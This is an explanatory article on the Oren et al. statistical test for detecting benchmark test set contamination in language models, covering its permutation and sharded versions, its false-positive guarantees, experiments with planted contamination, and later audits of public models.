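# The Oren et al. test for benchmark contamination in language models

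## What is test set contamination, and what did the authors set out to prove?

The Oren et al. test is a statistical test for whether a language model's training data included a particular benchmark. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) introduced it in October 2023 in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. Four of the five authors worked at Stanford University and the fifth, Faisal Ladhak, at Columbia. They presented the paper as an oral at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, where it received one of eleven honorable mentions. In *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards*, the awards committee (Choi, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) called the method "simple yet elegant".

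Running the test requires only the probabilities that the model gives to pieces of text, not access to the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

### How test questions get into training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks have a training part, which developers may use to teach a model the task, and a test part, which they should keep out of training. The test part of GSM8K, for instance, has 1,319 school-level maths problems. Test parts are often published with their answers so that anyone can rerun the evaluation.

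Developers train large language models on up to trillions of words of text crawled from the internet, which can include publicly posted benchmarks. Test set contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test questions in a model's training data. Sainz, Campos and colleagues collected early cases in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023). C4, a web corpus used to train several models, contained the test sets of several benchmarks because the crawl had picked them up from the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI tried to filter benchmarks out of GPT-3's training data, but a bug in the script let some through. Enough of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, got into GPT-4's training data that OpenAI gave up evaluating the model on it.

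Test data can end up in a model's training data even if the developer keeps out the official file. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, point to copies elsewhere on the web, which they consider nearly impossible to control. Licences help only somewhat. The dataset-hosting site Hugging Face carried copies of two datasets whose licences forbid such copies. Test questions can also leak after a chatbot is released, because researchers send them to it for evaluation and the company may then retrain on what users typed.

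Some benchmarks consist of public material from the start. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, comes from open-source projects that many model developers train on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting scores on it. The grading was flawed, and every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks.

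### What a leaked question does to a score

The 1,319 test problems in GSM8K are used to estimate how well a model solves school maths problems in general. This works only if the model handles them as it would any others. Once the questions and answers are in the training data, a correct answer may come from memorization, so the score is no longer evidence of how well the model would do on new problems.

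*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a small example with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters. After further training on 15,000 clean examples, the model averaged 42.47% across six benchmarks. A second copy, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the benchmarks (13,735 examples in all), averaged 53.27%, almost eleven points more with slightly less data. On one of the six, Minerva Math, the contaminated copy scored 44.49%, while a third copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.50%.

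The same thing happens in released models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, examined four public base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, answered a test question and then wrote out the next questions in the file, in order and with correct answers, though none of them was in its input. The paper then recomputed each score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four. The lower figure isn't the model's true level either, because ERNIE could presumably solve some of the leaked questions unaided, and the matching rule, which requires the complete question and answer almost character for character, will have missed other leaks.

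It is less clear how far the gain extends beyond the exact questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline up to about ten copies and jumped to the maximum at around a hundred. The whole gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

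Singh (2026) got a different result from rewording tasks in *LeakScale*. Singh wrote new multiple-choice tasks whose right answers depended on private facts that no model could work out, then taught each fact to one version of a model and withheld it from another. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, and a gain remained when Singh paraphrased the tasks. A likely reason is that Singh's models had one short fact to learn, which applies however the question is worded, while Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce whole solutions.

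Singh also distinguishes whether a model trained on a test item from how much that exposure changed its score, since an item can be in the training data without affecting the score. The Oren et al. test addresses only whether the exposure happened.

### Log probabilities and hypothesis tests

A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text, each given the tokens before it, yields the probability of the whole text. For long texts this product is minute, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

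$$\log p_\theta(s) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model and $s$ is the text. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the text's probability is their product, 0.01, and its log probability is about −4.6. Log probabilities are never above zero, and a higher one means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. Training raises the log probability of the training text, so log probabilities can be evidence of what the model was trained on.

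The rest of the vocabulary comes from ordinary statistics. Suppose a colleague settles who pays for coffee by tossing a coin from their own pocket, always calls heads, and wins nine times out of ten. The null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject, in this case that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Ten tosses of a fair coin can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 11 of those have nine or more heads, so the p-value is about 0.011. (This is not a 1.1% chance that the coin is fair. That chance would also depend on how many colleagues carry crooked coins.)

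If the office had agreed beforehand to object whenever the p-value fell below 0.05, an objection to a fair coin would be a false positive, and the rule would cap the false positive rate at 5%. Power is the probability of objecting when the coin is crooked. It can be low even when the false positive rate is also low. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time gives nine or more heads in ten tosses only about 38% of the time, so most such coins would go undetected, and the lack of an objection doesn't show that a coin is fair. For contamination, a false positive is a clean model wrongly flagged, and power is the probability that the test flags a contaminated model.

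One more term is particular to this test. Take a benchmark of three questions: A, whether the Nile is in Africa; B, whether penguins fly; C, whether iron is a metal. Its creator could publish them in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB or CBA. The benchmark is exchangeable if all six were equally likely to be the published one. A creator who shuffles the questions before uploading them guarantees this. So does drawing each question independently from the same source, which is the usual textbook assumption about datasets. A creator who sorts the questions by difficulty, or numbers them, breaks it. In general, for $n$ examples and any reordering $\pi$,

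$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p(x_{\pi_1}, \dots, x_{\pi_n})$$

where $p$ describes the process that produced the dataset and has nothing to do with any language model. The test relies on this property, because nothing in an exchangeable set of questions gives away which order its creator happened to publish.

### What an outsider could do in 2023

The simplest option was to trust the developer's own check, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, set the pattern for such checks. OpenAI searched for sequences of 13 words that appeared in both a benchmark and the training data, removed the affected questions to make a "clean" version, and concluded that contamination had not significantly changed the reported results. OpenAI also disclosed the filtering bug. But only the developer could run this kind of check, and it covered only the benchmarks the developer chose.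 Outsiders needed the training data to repeat it, and access did not get easier. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reports that no developer of the top ten models on one leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed the training data.

Such counts also produce both false positives and false negatives. The reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD quotes Wikipedia, so it overlaps with any corpus that includes Wikipedia, whether or not its questions leaked. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023) points out that matching runs of words cannot catch a paraphrased question.

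Outsiders could also look for contamination by prompting the model. In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (June 2023) asked ChatGPT to produce the first examples of well-known datasets. For CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences with the names marked, it gave back text and labels, including annotation mistakes such as China marked as a person, which is hard to explain by skill. For other datasets, ChatGPT invented examples in the right format, which Sainz and colleagues classed only as suspicious. Their post also relays Horace He's observation that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy programming-contest problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. The difference is striking, but it has no error rate attached, and the newer problems may have been harder.

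Golchin and Surdeanu made the prompting approach more systematic. For each of ten items in a dataset, they gave a model the dataset's name and the item's opening, and asked it to finish the item exactly. They flagged the dataset if GPT-4, acting as judge, found one exact match or two near-exact ones. These verdicts agreed with those of human experts in 92% to 100% of cases. But the experts also judged the completions without seeing the training data, so the agreement doesn't measure how often the method flags a clean model. When the researchers deliberately contaminated GPT-3.5 with three datasets, the method detected all three, but this is evidence about its power, not its false positive rate. They set the threshold by intuition and acknowledge that partial copies can occur by chance, since many datasets draw on web text.

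A variant of theirs did include a significance test of whether completions came closer to the original when the prompt named the dataset. But its null hypothesis concerns the effect of the name, which might also help a clean model by indicating the style of the text. Prompting also misses a good deal of contamination, because a model may have trained on a file without being able to reproduce it.

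The remaining option was membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* at about the same time as Oren's group. They looked at the least likely tokens in a text, assuming that unfamiliar text contains more very unlikely ones. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) instead compared a model's perplexity on a benchmark (roughly, how badly it predicts each token on average) with its perplexity on memorised text and on clean text.

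Both can mislead because a text can be predictable even if the model never trained on it. Any competent model assigns a high log probability to a plain sentence on a common subject. Any cut-off between "seen" and "unseen" therefore depends on comparison texts that differ from the suspect text only in exposure, and such texts are hard to find. Fu and colleagues, who reviewed 50 papers on detection, tested several methods of this kind on data that models had demonstrably trained on and found that they could perform about as poorly as random guessing.

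So in 2023 an outsider could have reasons, some of them strong, to suspect contamination. But without the developer's help, no method limited how often it would flag a model that had never trained on the benchmark.

### The guarantee the authors wanted

Oren and colleagues set out to supply that limit. Their null hypothesis is that the model $\theta$ is statistically independent of the benchmark $X$. To make sense of this, they treat the model as the outcome of a random process, since the developer's training data could have turned out differently. Independence then means that knowing the exact file that the benchmark's creator published gives no information about the model that came out of training. The authors wanted a test with

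$$P(\text{test flags the model} \mid \theta \text{ independent of } X) \le \alpha$$

where the user picks $\alpha$ in advance. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a single run of the test flags a clean model at most one time in a hundred. This is the sense of "proving" in the title. A flag is a statistical finding with a known error rate, and it still leaves that small chance of a mistake.

Oren and colleagues explain why no similar guarantee is possible for power, the probability of detecting contamination when it exists. Someone could hide an encrypted copy of a benchmark inside a model's weights. The model would then clearly depend on the benchmark, but this would be nearly impossible to detect, even with access to the weights. They therefore aimed to detect what they call benign contamination, in which a test file accidentally gets through the filters and the model trains on it like any other document.

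They also restricted themselves to one kind of access, in which the tester submits a text and receives only its log probability. The paper calls this "black box" access, but it requires more than the term suggests, because someone who can only read a chatbot's replies cannot see log probabilities and so cannot run the test. In 2023, some developers provided this access to their commercial models through a programming interface. It was also available for models such as Meta's LLaMA 2, which anyone could download even though the training data was secret.

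## How does the order of the questions reveal that a model has seen them?

Membership inference usually lacks a suitable comparison text, but a shuffled copy of a benchmark comes close to one because it has the same questions in the same words. Oren and colleagues therefore compare the log probability of the questions in their published order, called the canonical order, with the log probabilities of random shuffles. The canonical order's log probability should be typical of the shuffles if the model is clean, but may be unusually high if the model trained on the published file.

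### The symmetry under the null hypothesis

Let $\text{seq}(X)$ be the benchmark's examples joined end to end into one text, and let $X_\pi$ be the same examples in a random order, with every order equally likely. Proposition 1 of the paper holds that if the dataset is exchangeable and the model $\theta$ is independent of it, then

$$\log p_\theta(\text{seq}(X)) \overset{d}{=} \log p_\theta(\text{seq}(X_\pi))$$

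The $d$ means that the two sides have the same distribution, not that they are equal.

The dataset is exchangeable, so the published text $\text{seq}(X)$ has the same distribution as the shuffled text $\text{seq}(X_\pi)$. The model $\theta$ is independent of the dataset, so the pair $(\theta, \text{seq}(X))$ also has the same distribution as $(\theta, \text{seq}(X_\pi))$. The log probability is a fixed function of such a pair, so it has the same distribution for the published and shuffled texts.

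Any clean model will still score some orders above others. Given the questions about the Nile, penguins and iron (A, B and C), it might score BCA highest for reasons of style or topic. The proposition implies only that the creator was no more likely to have published that order than any other, so the canonical order has a one in six chance of scoring highest.

### What training on the file changes

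The log probability of the file splits into one term per question, each given the questions before it:

$$\log p_\theta(\text{seq}(X)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

If question B follows question A in the file, training on the file raises the probability that the model assigns to B after A. Shuffling the questions so that B follows a different one removes this gain.

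Suppose a model gives each of the three questions a log probability of −20 whatever comes before it, so that every order totals −60. Training on the order ABC then adds 3 to B's log probability when B follows A, and 3 to C's when C follows B. The total for ABC rises to −54. BCA and CAB each contain one of these two pairs, so their totals rise to −57, while the other three orders stay at −60. If the model had instead memorized the questions separately, and each had risen to −10, all six orders would total −30, and comparing them would not reveal the memorization.

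The test detects memory of the sequence, so it works only if models have such memory. Oren and colleagues expected that they would, because training raises the log probability of the file in its canonical order, and earlier research on memorization suggested that many models retain the order of examples word for word.

A benchmark is often too long for a model to process at once. Oren et al. therefore slide a window along the file in steps of half the window's length, so that after the opening stretch the model always has a good deal of preceding text to predict from.

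### The permutation test

The basic version of the test ranks the canonical order among $m$ random shuffles. Writing $\ell$ for the log probability of a file in a given order, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \ell(X_{\pi_j}) > \ell(X)\}}{m + 1}$$

where the count is the number of shuffles that score above the canonical order. (The paper's prose describes the count the other way round, but this is its formula.) Under the null hypothesis the canonical order is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, so a p-value of 0.05 or less turns up at most 5% of the time.

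A benchmark of four questions, for example, has $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ orders, few enough to score them all, so $m$ is 23. If the canonical order scores highest, the count is zero and $p = 1/24$, about 0.042. If one other order scores higher, $p$ is $2/24$, about 0.083, and the result is no longer significant at 0.05.

The guarantee depends on the added 1 in the formula. With 19 shuffles, the canonical order comes first one time in 20 even if the model is clean. Dividing the count by $m$ would give a p-value of zero for something that happens 5% of the time. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake to be common in genetics. If researchers run 30,000 tests with 1,000 shuffles each, and there are no real effects, about 30 of the p-values will be exactly zero, and no correction for the number of tests will remove them. The corrected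 formula gives slightly too large a p-value when the same shuffle can come up twice, but this hardly matters for real benchmarks, since even ten questions have 3.6 million possible orders.

Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, proved that the false positive rate stays at or below $\alpha$ for any number of random shuffles, provided the original order is counted among them. Their proof requires the set of possible rearrangements to form a group, which means roughly that undoing a rearrangement, or applying one after another, always gives another member of the set. The set of all possible orders of a file meets this condition. If a tester keeps only the shuffles that separate every pair of neighbouring questions, the condition fails and the theorem no longer applies. Hemerik and Goeman describe a similar case in which researchers used only "balanced" rearrangements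 and got too many false positives.

Ties can also make a clean model look contaminated if the test counts only shuffles that score strictly higher than the canonical order. Ties are rare in long texts, but a clean model that ignores everything before the current question would give every order the same log probability. That model would get the lowest possible p-value, because no shuffle would score higher. Counting shuffles that score at least as high as the canonical order would give it a p-value of 1. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) counts them this way, with 10,000 shuffles for each pairing of a model with a benchmark.

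With $m$ shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(m+1)$, so even 10,000 shuffles cannot produce one below $1/10{,}001$. Each shuffle requires a full pass of the model over the file. This limit matters when someone runs many tests. An auditor who checks 100 pairs of models and benchmarks, and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive, can divide 0.05 by 100 and require a p-value of at most 0.0005 for each pair. That takes at least 1,999 shuffles per pair, and with that minimum, the model must assign the canonical order a higher probability than every shuffled order. Oren and colleagues report a p-value of $1.96 \times 10^{-11}$ from their other test. Reaching that value by counting shuffles would take about 50 billion passes over the file.

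The test can also miss contamination. A model may assign higher probability to some orders for reasons unrelated to training, for instance because two near-identical questions happen to be side by side. A few such shuffles can score higher than the canonical order even when the model trained on the file, which is enough to hide the contamination at a strict threshold.

### The sharded test

The authors' main version asks only that the canonical order score above the average shuffle, and checks this in many places along the file:

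1. Cut the file, in its canonical order, into $r$ contiguous blocks, or shards, of roughly equal size.
2. Compute the log probability of each shard as it stands.
3. Shuffle the questions within each shard $m$ times, and take the mean log probability of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this mean from the log probability of the unshuffled shard, which gives one difference $s_i$ per shard.
5. Run a one-sided t-test on the $r$ differences, to see whether their mean is further above zero than chance would explain.

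If $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the differences and $\hat\sigma$ their standard deviation, the t-test uses

$$t = \frac{\bar{s}}{\hat\sigma / \sqrt{r}}$$

and looks up how often a value this large would occur if the true mean were zero.

Suppose five shards give differences of 2.1, 0.4, 1.6, −0.3 and 1.2. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is about 0.96, so $t$ is $1.0 / (0.96/\sqrt{5})$, or about 2.34. With five observations, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. The canonical order scored lower than the shuffled orders in the fourth shard, but its higher scores in the other four outweighed this.

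If the file were ten times as long and its 50 shards had the same mean and standard deviation, $t$ would rise to about 7.4 and the p-value would fall to roughly $10^{-9}$. With 50 shuffles per shard, this requires the equivalent of about 51 passes over the file, one for the original order and 50 for the shuffles. The permutation test would need about a billion passes to reach the same p-value.

The saving comes from how the p-value is calculated. The permutation test counts how many shuffles beat the canonical order, so the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. The t-test uses the size of the differences and the bell-shaped distribution that averages tend to follow, so it can calculate the probability of results far more extreme than any shuffle produced. A modest lead for the canonical order can therefore give a tiny p-value if it recurs across many shards.

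Researchers still use this version with small variations. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) applies it to eight small models and AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, using 10 shards and 30 shuffles per shard. It standardizes the differences so that a shard with unusually variable scores does not dominate the average. None of the eight models gave a significant result. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, the mean difference was +0.16 and the p-value was 0.45.

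### How far each guarantee reaches

The abstract that Oren and colleagues published at ICLR promises "exact false positive guarantees". That is right for the permutation test, which is valid for a benchmark of any size and any number of shuffles. For the sharded test the paper proves less. Theorem 2 assumes that the null hypothesis is true, that the examples are independent draws from the same source, and that the log probabilities have finite variance. Then

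$$|P(p < \alpha) - \alpha| \to 0 \quad \text{as } m \to \infty$$

so the false positive rate approaches $\alpha$ in the limit but can differ from it in any actual run.

The limit in the paper's theorem, in which $m$ grows, is confusing as printed because the paper defines $m$ as the number of shuffles per shard and $r$ as the number of shards. The t-test relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent quantities is approximately normal, so the number of shards must grow. A tester with five shards has only five differences to average, however many shuffles they use. More shuffles give a steadier estimate of each shard's mean, which helps to detect contamination, but the differences average zero for a clean model even with one shuffle per shard. In the experiments, the paper swaps the letters and uses $m$ for the number of shards, and on that reading the paper's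 theorem is correct.

The number of shards needed depends on how skewed the differences are. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) examines a severe case, the exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side. With that distribution, a one-sided t-test needs more than 4,578 observations before its error rate is within 10% of the intended 2.5%. Differences between shards are probably much less skewed, since each sums over many questions. Oren and colleagues consider fewer than ten shards too few, so the five-shard example above only illustrates the arithmetic.

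The test's very small p-values are its least trustworthy. *Tail approximations for the Student t-, F-, and Welch statistics* (Zholud, 2014) shows that, for a fixed number of observations, the true probability of an extreme $t$ differs from the textbook value by a factor that depends on the shape of the data's distribution and does not shrink as $t$ grows. For five values from a flat distribution centred on zero, Zholud's formula puts this factor at about nine. A sharded p-value of $10^{-11}$ is still strong evidence, since even a thousandfold error would leave it at $10^{-8}$, but it is not a reliable estimate of the chance of flagging an uncontaminated model.

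An exact alternative to the t-test requires almost no extra computation, though Oren and colleagues do not propose it. The auditor adds up the log probabilities of the unshuffled shards, does the same for the first shuffle of every shard, then for the second, and so on, and ranks the unshuffled total among the others. Rearrangements within shards also form a group, so the theorem of Hemerik and Goeman covers this ranking. The p-value again cannot fall below $1/(m+1)$, but the auditor can check that a result at an ordinary threshold doesn't depend on the t-test.

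### What a random shuffle adds

If the benchmark's creator shuffled the file at random, the examples are exchangeable, and the proof of Proposition 1 supports a stronger conclusion than the one stated in the paper.

If a benchmark's questions were put in random order before publication, a flag from the permutation test is evidence that information about that order got into the model. The model can depend on the questions themselves in any way. It may have trained on each one separately, on the textbook they came from, or on a copy of the file in a different random order. As long as the published order did not reach the model, that order is still a uniformly random pick from all the possible ones. It is then equally likely to take any place among the shuffles, so the test flags the model with probability at most $\alpha$. This holds even though the paper's null hypothesis is strictly false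 for such a model, because the model does depend on the benchmark.

An old experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher works in the same way. A woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. In Fisher's design, she receives eight cups in random order and has to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a guesser has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. Hemerik and Goeman (2019) argue in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* that this was a randomization test, not a permutation test as people commonly call it, because its validity comes from the experimenter's random arrangement of the cups.

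Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, explain why the difference matters even when the calculation is the same. If nobody randomized the thing being shuffled, the p-value depends on an assumption that may later be open to doubt. They reanalysed an Australian trial in which six hospital wards lost their weekend services one after another, in random order. Shuffling the order of the wards gave a p-value of 0.083 for an effect on length of stay. Shuffling the months of admission, which nobody had randomized, gave one below 0.0001 from the same data and the same measure of effect. The smaller p-value may be less reliable, because patients with seasonal illnesses don't arrive in random months. The same doubt applies to any benchmark whose creator did not shuffle it, and some benchmarks are clearly not exchangeable.

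*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that bounding the false positives of a test for training data requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the data in question. Outsiders cannot retrain a large commercial model to find out. The usual substitute is to compare the data with text the model has not seen, but this fails because text published after the model's training differs in topic and style, and unpublished drafts of an article differ in quality from the final version.

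They make an exception for data that someone drew at random. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article. A tester can rank the real number among all the alternatives by how well the model predicts each. If the site drew the item $x$ uniformly from a set $\mathcal{X}$, independently of the model, then

$$P(x \text{ ranks among the top } k) \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

For any fixed model, at most $k$ items can hold the top $k$ ranks, and the site was equally likely to draw any item. A model may happen to rank a particular item highly, but this doesn't matter because the site was unlikely to draw that item.

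Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the Oren et al. test, but their lemma applies to it directly when the creator shuffled the file. The random item is the question order, and the alternatives are all other orders. For four questions and $k = 1$, the bound is $1/24$, as before. Real benchmarks have too many orders to list, so the tester ranks the canonical order among a random sample of them. The added 1 in the p-value formula keeps the result exact.

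The lemma holds only if publishing the item does not influence other text that the model trains on. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a list. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the web has so many pages about Harry Potter. The order of a benchmark's questions is much less likely to violate the condition, since people rarely write about it. But a tutorial might print the first twenty questions, and a model that trained on the tutorial would learn part of the order without training on the benchmark file.

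In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the shuffled order of training data to trace where a model came from. If a developer trained a model on randomly ordered data, another model built on that model should tend to give higher log probabilities to examples that came later in training, while an independent model should show no such trend. They tested over 40 models derived from the open Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases.

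## How much contamination can the test detect, and what does it miss?

Measuring the test's power requires a model with known contamination, so Oren and colleagues made one. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 20.2 billion tokens, almost all of it Wikipedia text, and inserted ten test sets into this data between 1 and 100 times each. Most of the sets had about 1,000 questions, and all the copies together made up less than 0.1% of the training data. The researchers shuffled each set beforehand to make it exchangeable. These are the results for seven of the ten:

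| Test set | Questions | Copies | p, permutation test | p, sharded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 1.96 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 0.009 | 3.43 × 10⁻¹³ |
| PIQA | 1,000 | 50 | 0.009 | too small to compute |
| MMLU high-school psychology | 544 | 100 | 0.009 | too small to compute |

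Neither version of the test flagged any of the three sets with a single copy, and both flagged all seven sets with ten or more. The permutation test used 100 shuffles, so its lowest possible p-value was 1/101, which the paper prints as 0.009. All seven sets got this value, which means the model gave the canonical order a higher likelihood than every shuffle. The detections at ten copies don't depend on the t-test's approximation, because the permutation test, which has an exact guarantee, made them too.

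Oren and colleagues trained a second model on fewer copies of the same test sets to study detection between one copy and ten. In the paper, they put the detection threshold at around four copies. Their conference slides give a detection rate of about 50% for two to four copies, but this figure is rough because only four test sets had those counts. The length of the questions also varied, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of copies from that of the text. For example, MNLI and TruthfulQA both had four copies, but MNLI has about 235 tokens per question and TruthfulQA about 25.

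On the six planted sets of 1,000 questions, the test worked best with 10 to 20 shards, because using more shards leaves fewer questions in each. Using more than about 25 shuffles per shard improved the test little.

Oren and colleagues expect the test to do at least as well in practice, since many real test sets are longer and larger models memorize more. Other differences should make contamination harder to detect. Current models train on trillions of tokens, so a few copies of a benchmark make up a far smaller share of the data than in this experiment, and the model has more time to forget them. Many developers also remove duplicate documents, so a file that appears on twenty websites may appear in the training data only once or twice. The planted models are too small to show which effect is larger.

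### The problem of a single copy

Min-K% Prob, a test that doesn't depend on order, also fails at one copy. This method, from Shi and colleagues, is based on a text's least likely tokens. Oren's group compared it with their own test in a reply to reviewers, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reprint in *RPC-Bench*, a benchmark made from peer reviews. Oren's group ran it on passages from the planted test sets, with the cut-off set to flag 5% of clean passages. It flagged 3% of the BoolQ passages and 2% of the HellaSwag passages, no more than it would for clean text. It flagged all of the passages from MNLI, which had ten copies.

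A single copy may not affect scores much. Oren and colleagues cite earlier research in which one copy barely changed performance, and the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on MATH stayed near their baseline scores with up to about ten copies. If this held generally, the order test would usually detect contamination before it had much effect. But *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that the larger Llama models gained more from a given amount of overlap with their training data on all but one of the benchmarks compared. One copy could therefore raise a large model's score even if it has little effect on a small model's.

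Oren's group released their contaminated models so that others could look for a better test. The code repository, tatsu-lab's *test_set_contamination*, has another 1.4-billion-parameter model, with six test sets inserted once and six inserted twice, and three smaller models trained on the same sets. The group planned a leaderboard for tests that return valid p-values, but the repository's page lists it as "soon to come".

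*Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (2024) tested seven methods on two of these test sets. A method's score is how often it ranks a question from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would score 50%. The best method scored 54.0% on PubMedQA, which appeared once in the training data, and 51.9% on CommonsenseQA, which appeared twice. That method trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations, so it also needs more access to the model than the order test does.

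Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, built a stricter version of the classifier that corrects for ordinary differences between the two groups of texts. Braun found no contamination with it in the released models at either copy count tested. One result initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but its p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction.

Neither attempt solved the problem, but both score questions separately and ignore their order, so a more sensitive order test might still detect a single copy.

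### The audit of 2023

Oren and colleagues also ran the sharded test on four publicly available models: LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They used 50 shards and 250 shuffles per shard, and tested at most the first 5,000 questions of each benchmark. At these settings, the test could check a seven-billion-parameter model against 65 files in under a day.

Excluding MMLU, which needed special treatment, the audit tested four models on seven benchmarks, making 28 comparisons. Only one p-value was below 0.05, the 0.001 for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,376 school science questions. The next lowest was 0.084, for GPT-2 XL on LAMBADA. Even if none of the models were contaminated, 28 comparisons would produce one or two p-values below 0.05 on average.

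The ARC-Easy p-value of 0.001 is harder to dismiss as chance, but it still needs a correction for the number of tests. Three MMLU results bring the number of comparisons to 31. Dividing 0.05 by 31 gives a threshold of about 0.0016, which the ARC-Easy result only just meets. If all 31 comparisons were clean and independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.001 or less would be about 3%.

Counting only 31 comparisons also makes it easier for the finding to reach significance. Oren and colleagues ran other tests while developing the method and acknowledge that they cannot say how many should count. With 50 comparisons, the significance threshold would be 0.001, exactly the reported p-value, so they were right to call the result borderline.

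Oren et al. concluded from the other p-values that the models had probably not seen most of these test sets more than two to ten times. This assumes that the results of the experiment with planted test sets also apply to models that were trained on different data and are, in some cases, several times larger. The conclusion also covers only copies of a test set in its published order.

The results for Pythia show how much this restriction matters. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* directly searched the Pile, the large public text collection used to train Pythia, for text that overlaps with benchmarks. It lists PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, among the benchmarks with substantial overlap. The order test found no evidence of PIQA contamination in Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.956). These findings can both be correct because a corpus can contain many passages that match a benchmark's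 questions without containing the benchmark file itself.

Later audits with the same test reported more contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), an evaluation of models in many languages, used a p-value threshold of 0.001 and reported contamination in every model tested except the base version of Gemma. The flagged datasets included XCOPA and XQuAD, which contain translated questions. These results are reliable only if the examples in each file were exchangeable.

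### Contamination that leaves no trace in the order

Oren et al. claim only that the test can detect accidental contamination in which the model trained on the test set word for word. They do not claim that it can detect contamination someone has deliberately concealed. Such accidents happen. In the reply that Chen and colleagues reprint, Oren's group reports that it searched the Pile and found many small datasets with their examples in order, including a list of news headlines from the code repository of an annotation tool.

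The test probably misses paraphrased or translated questions. Braun lists paraphrase among its blind spots, together with copies of the file in a different format. But if someone paraphrased a whole file and kept its order, a model could still learn which topics follow which, and this might slightly raise the log probability of the original order. The size of this effect is unknown. If the paraphrases are scattered across the web, the model can't learn the order from them.

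Methods that score individual questions can do better here. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) further trained a small Pythia model on data that included four copies each of some SQuAD questions. They measured how much this raised the log probability of those questions relative to other SQuAD questions. Averaged over five runs, the effect was 1.01 standardized units for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled, and about zero when the model saw only the answers. The ranking was the same in every run, but with only five runs, no difference between neighbouring conditions in the ranking is significant after correction. Shihab and colleagues planned an order test but did not run it.

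*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes loosely matching duplicates as extremely hard to detect and notes that they may have arisen independently of the benchmark. Two people can write nearly the same maths problem without either copying the other, so even finding such a duplicate in the training data would not prove a leak.

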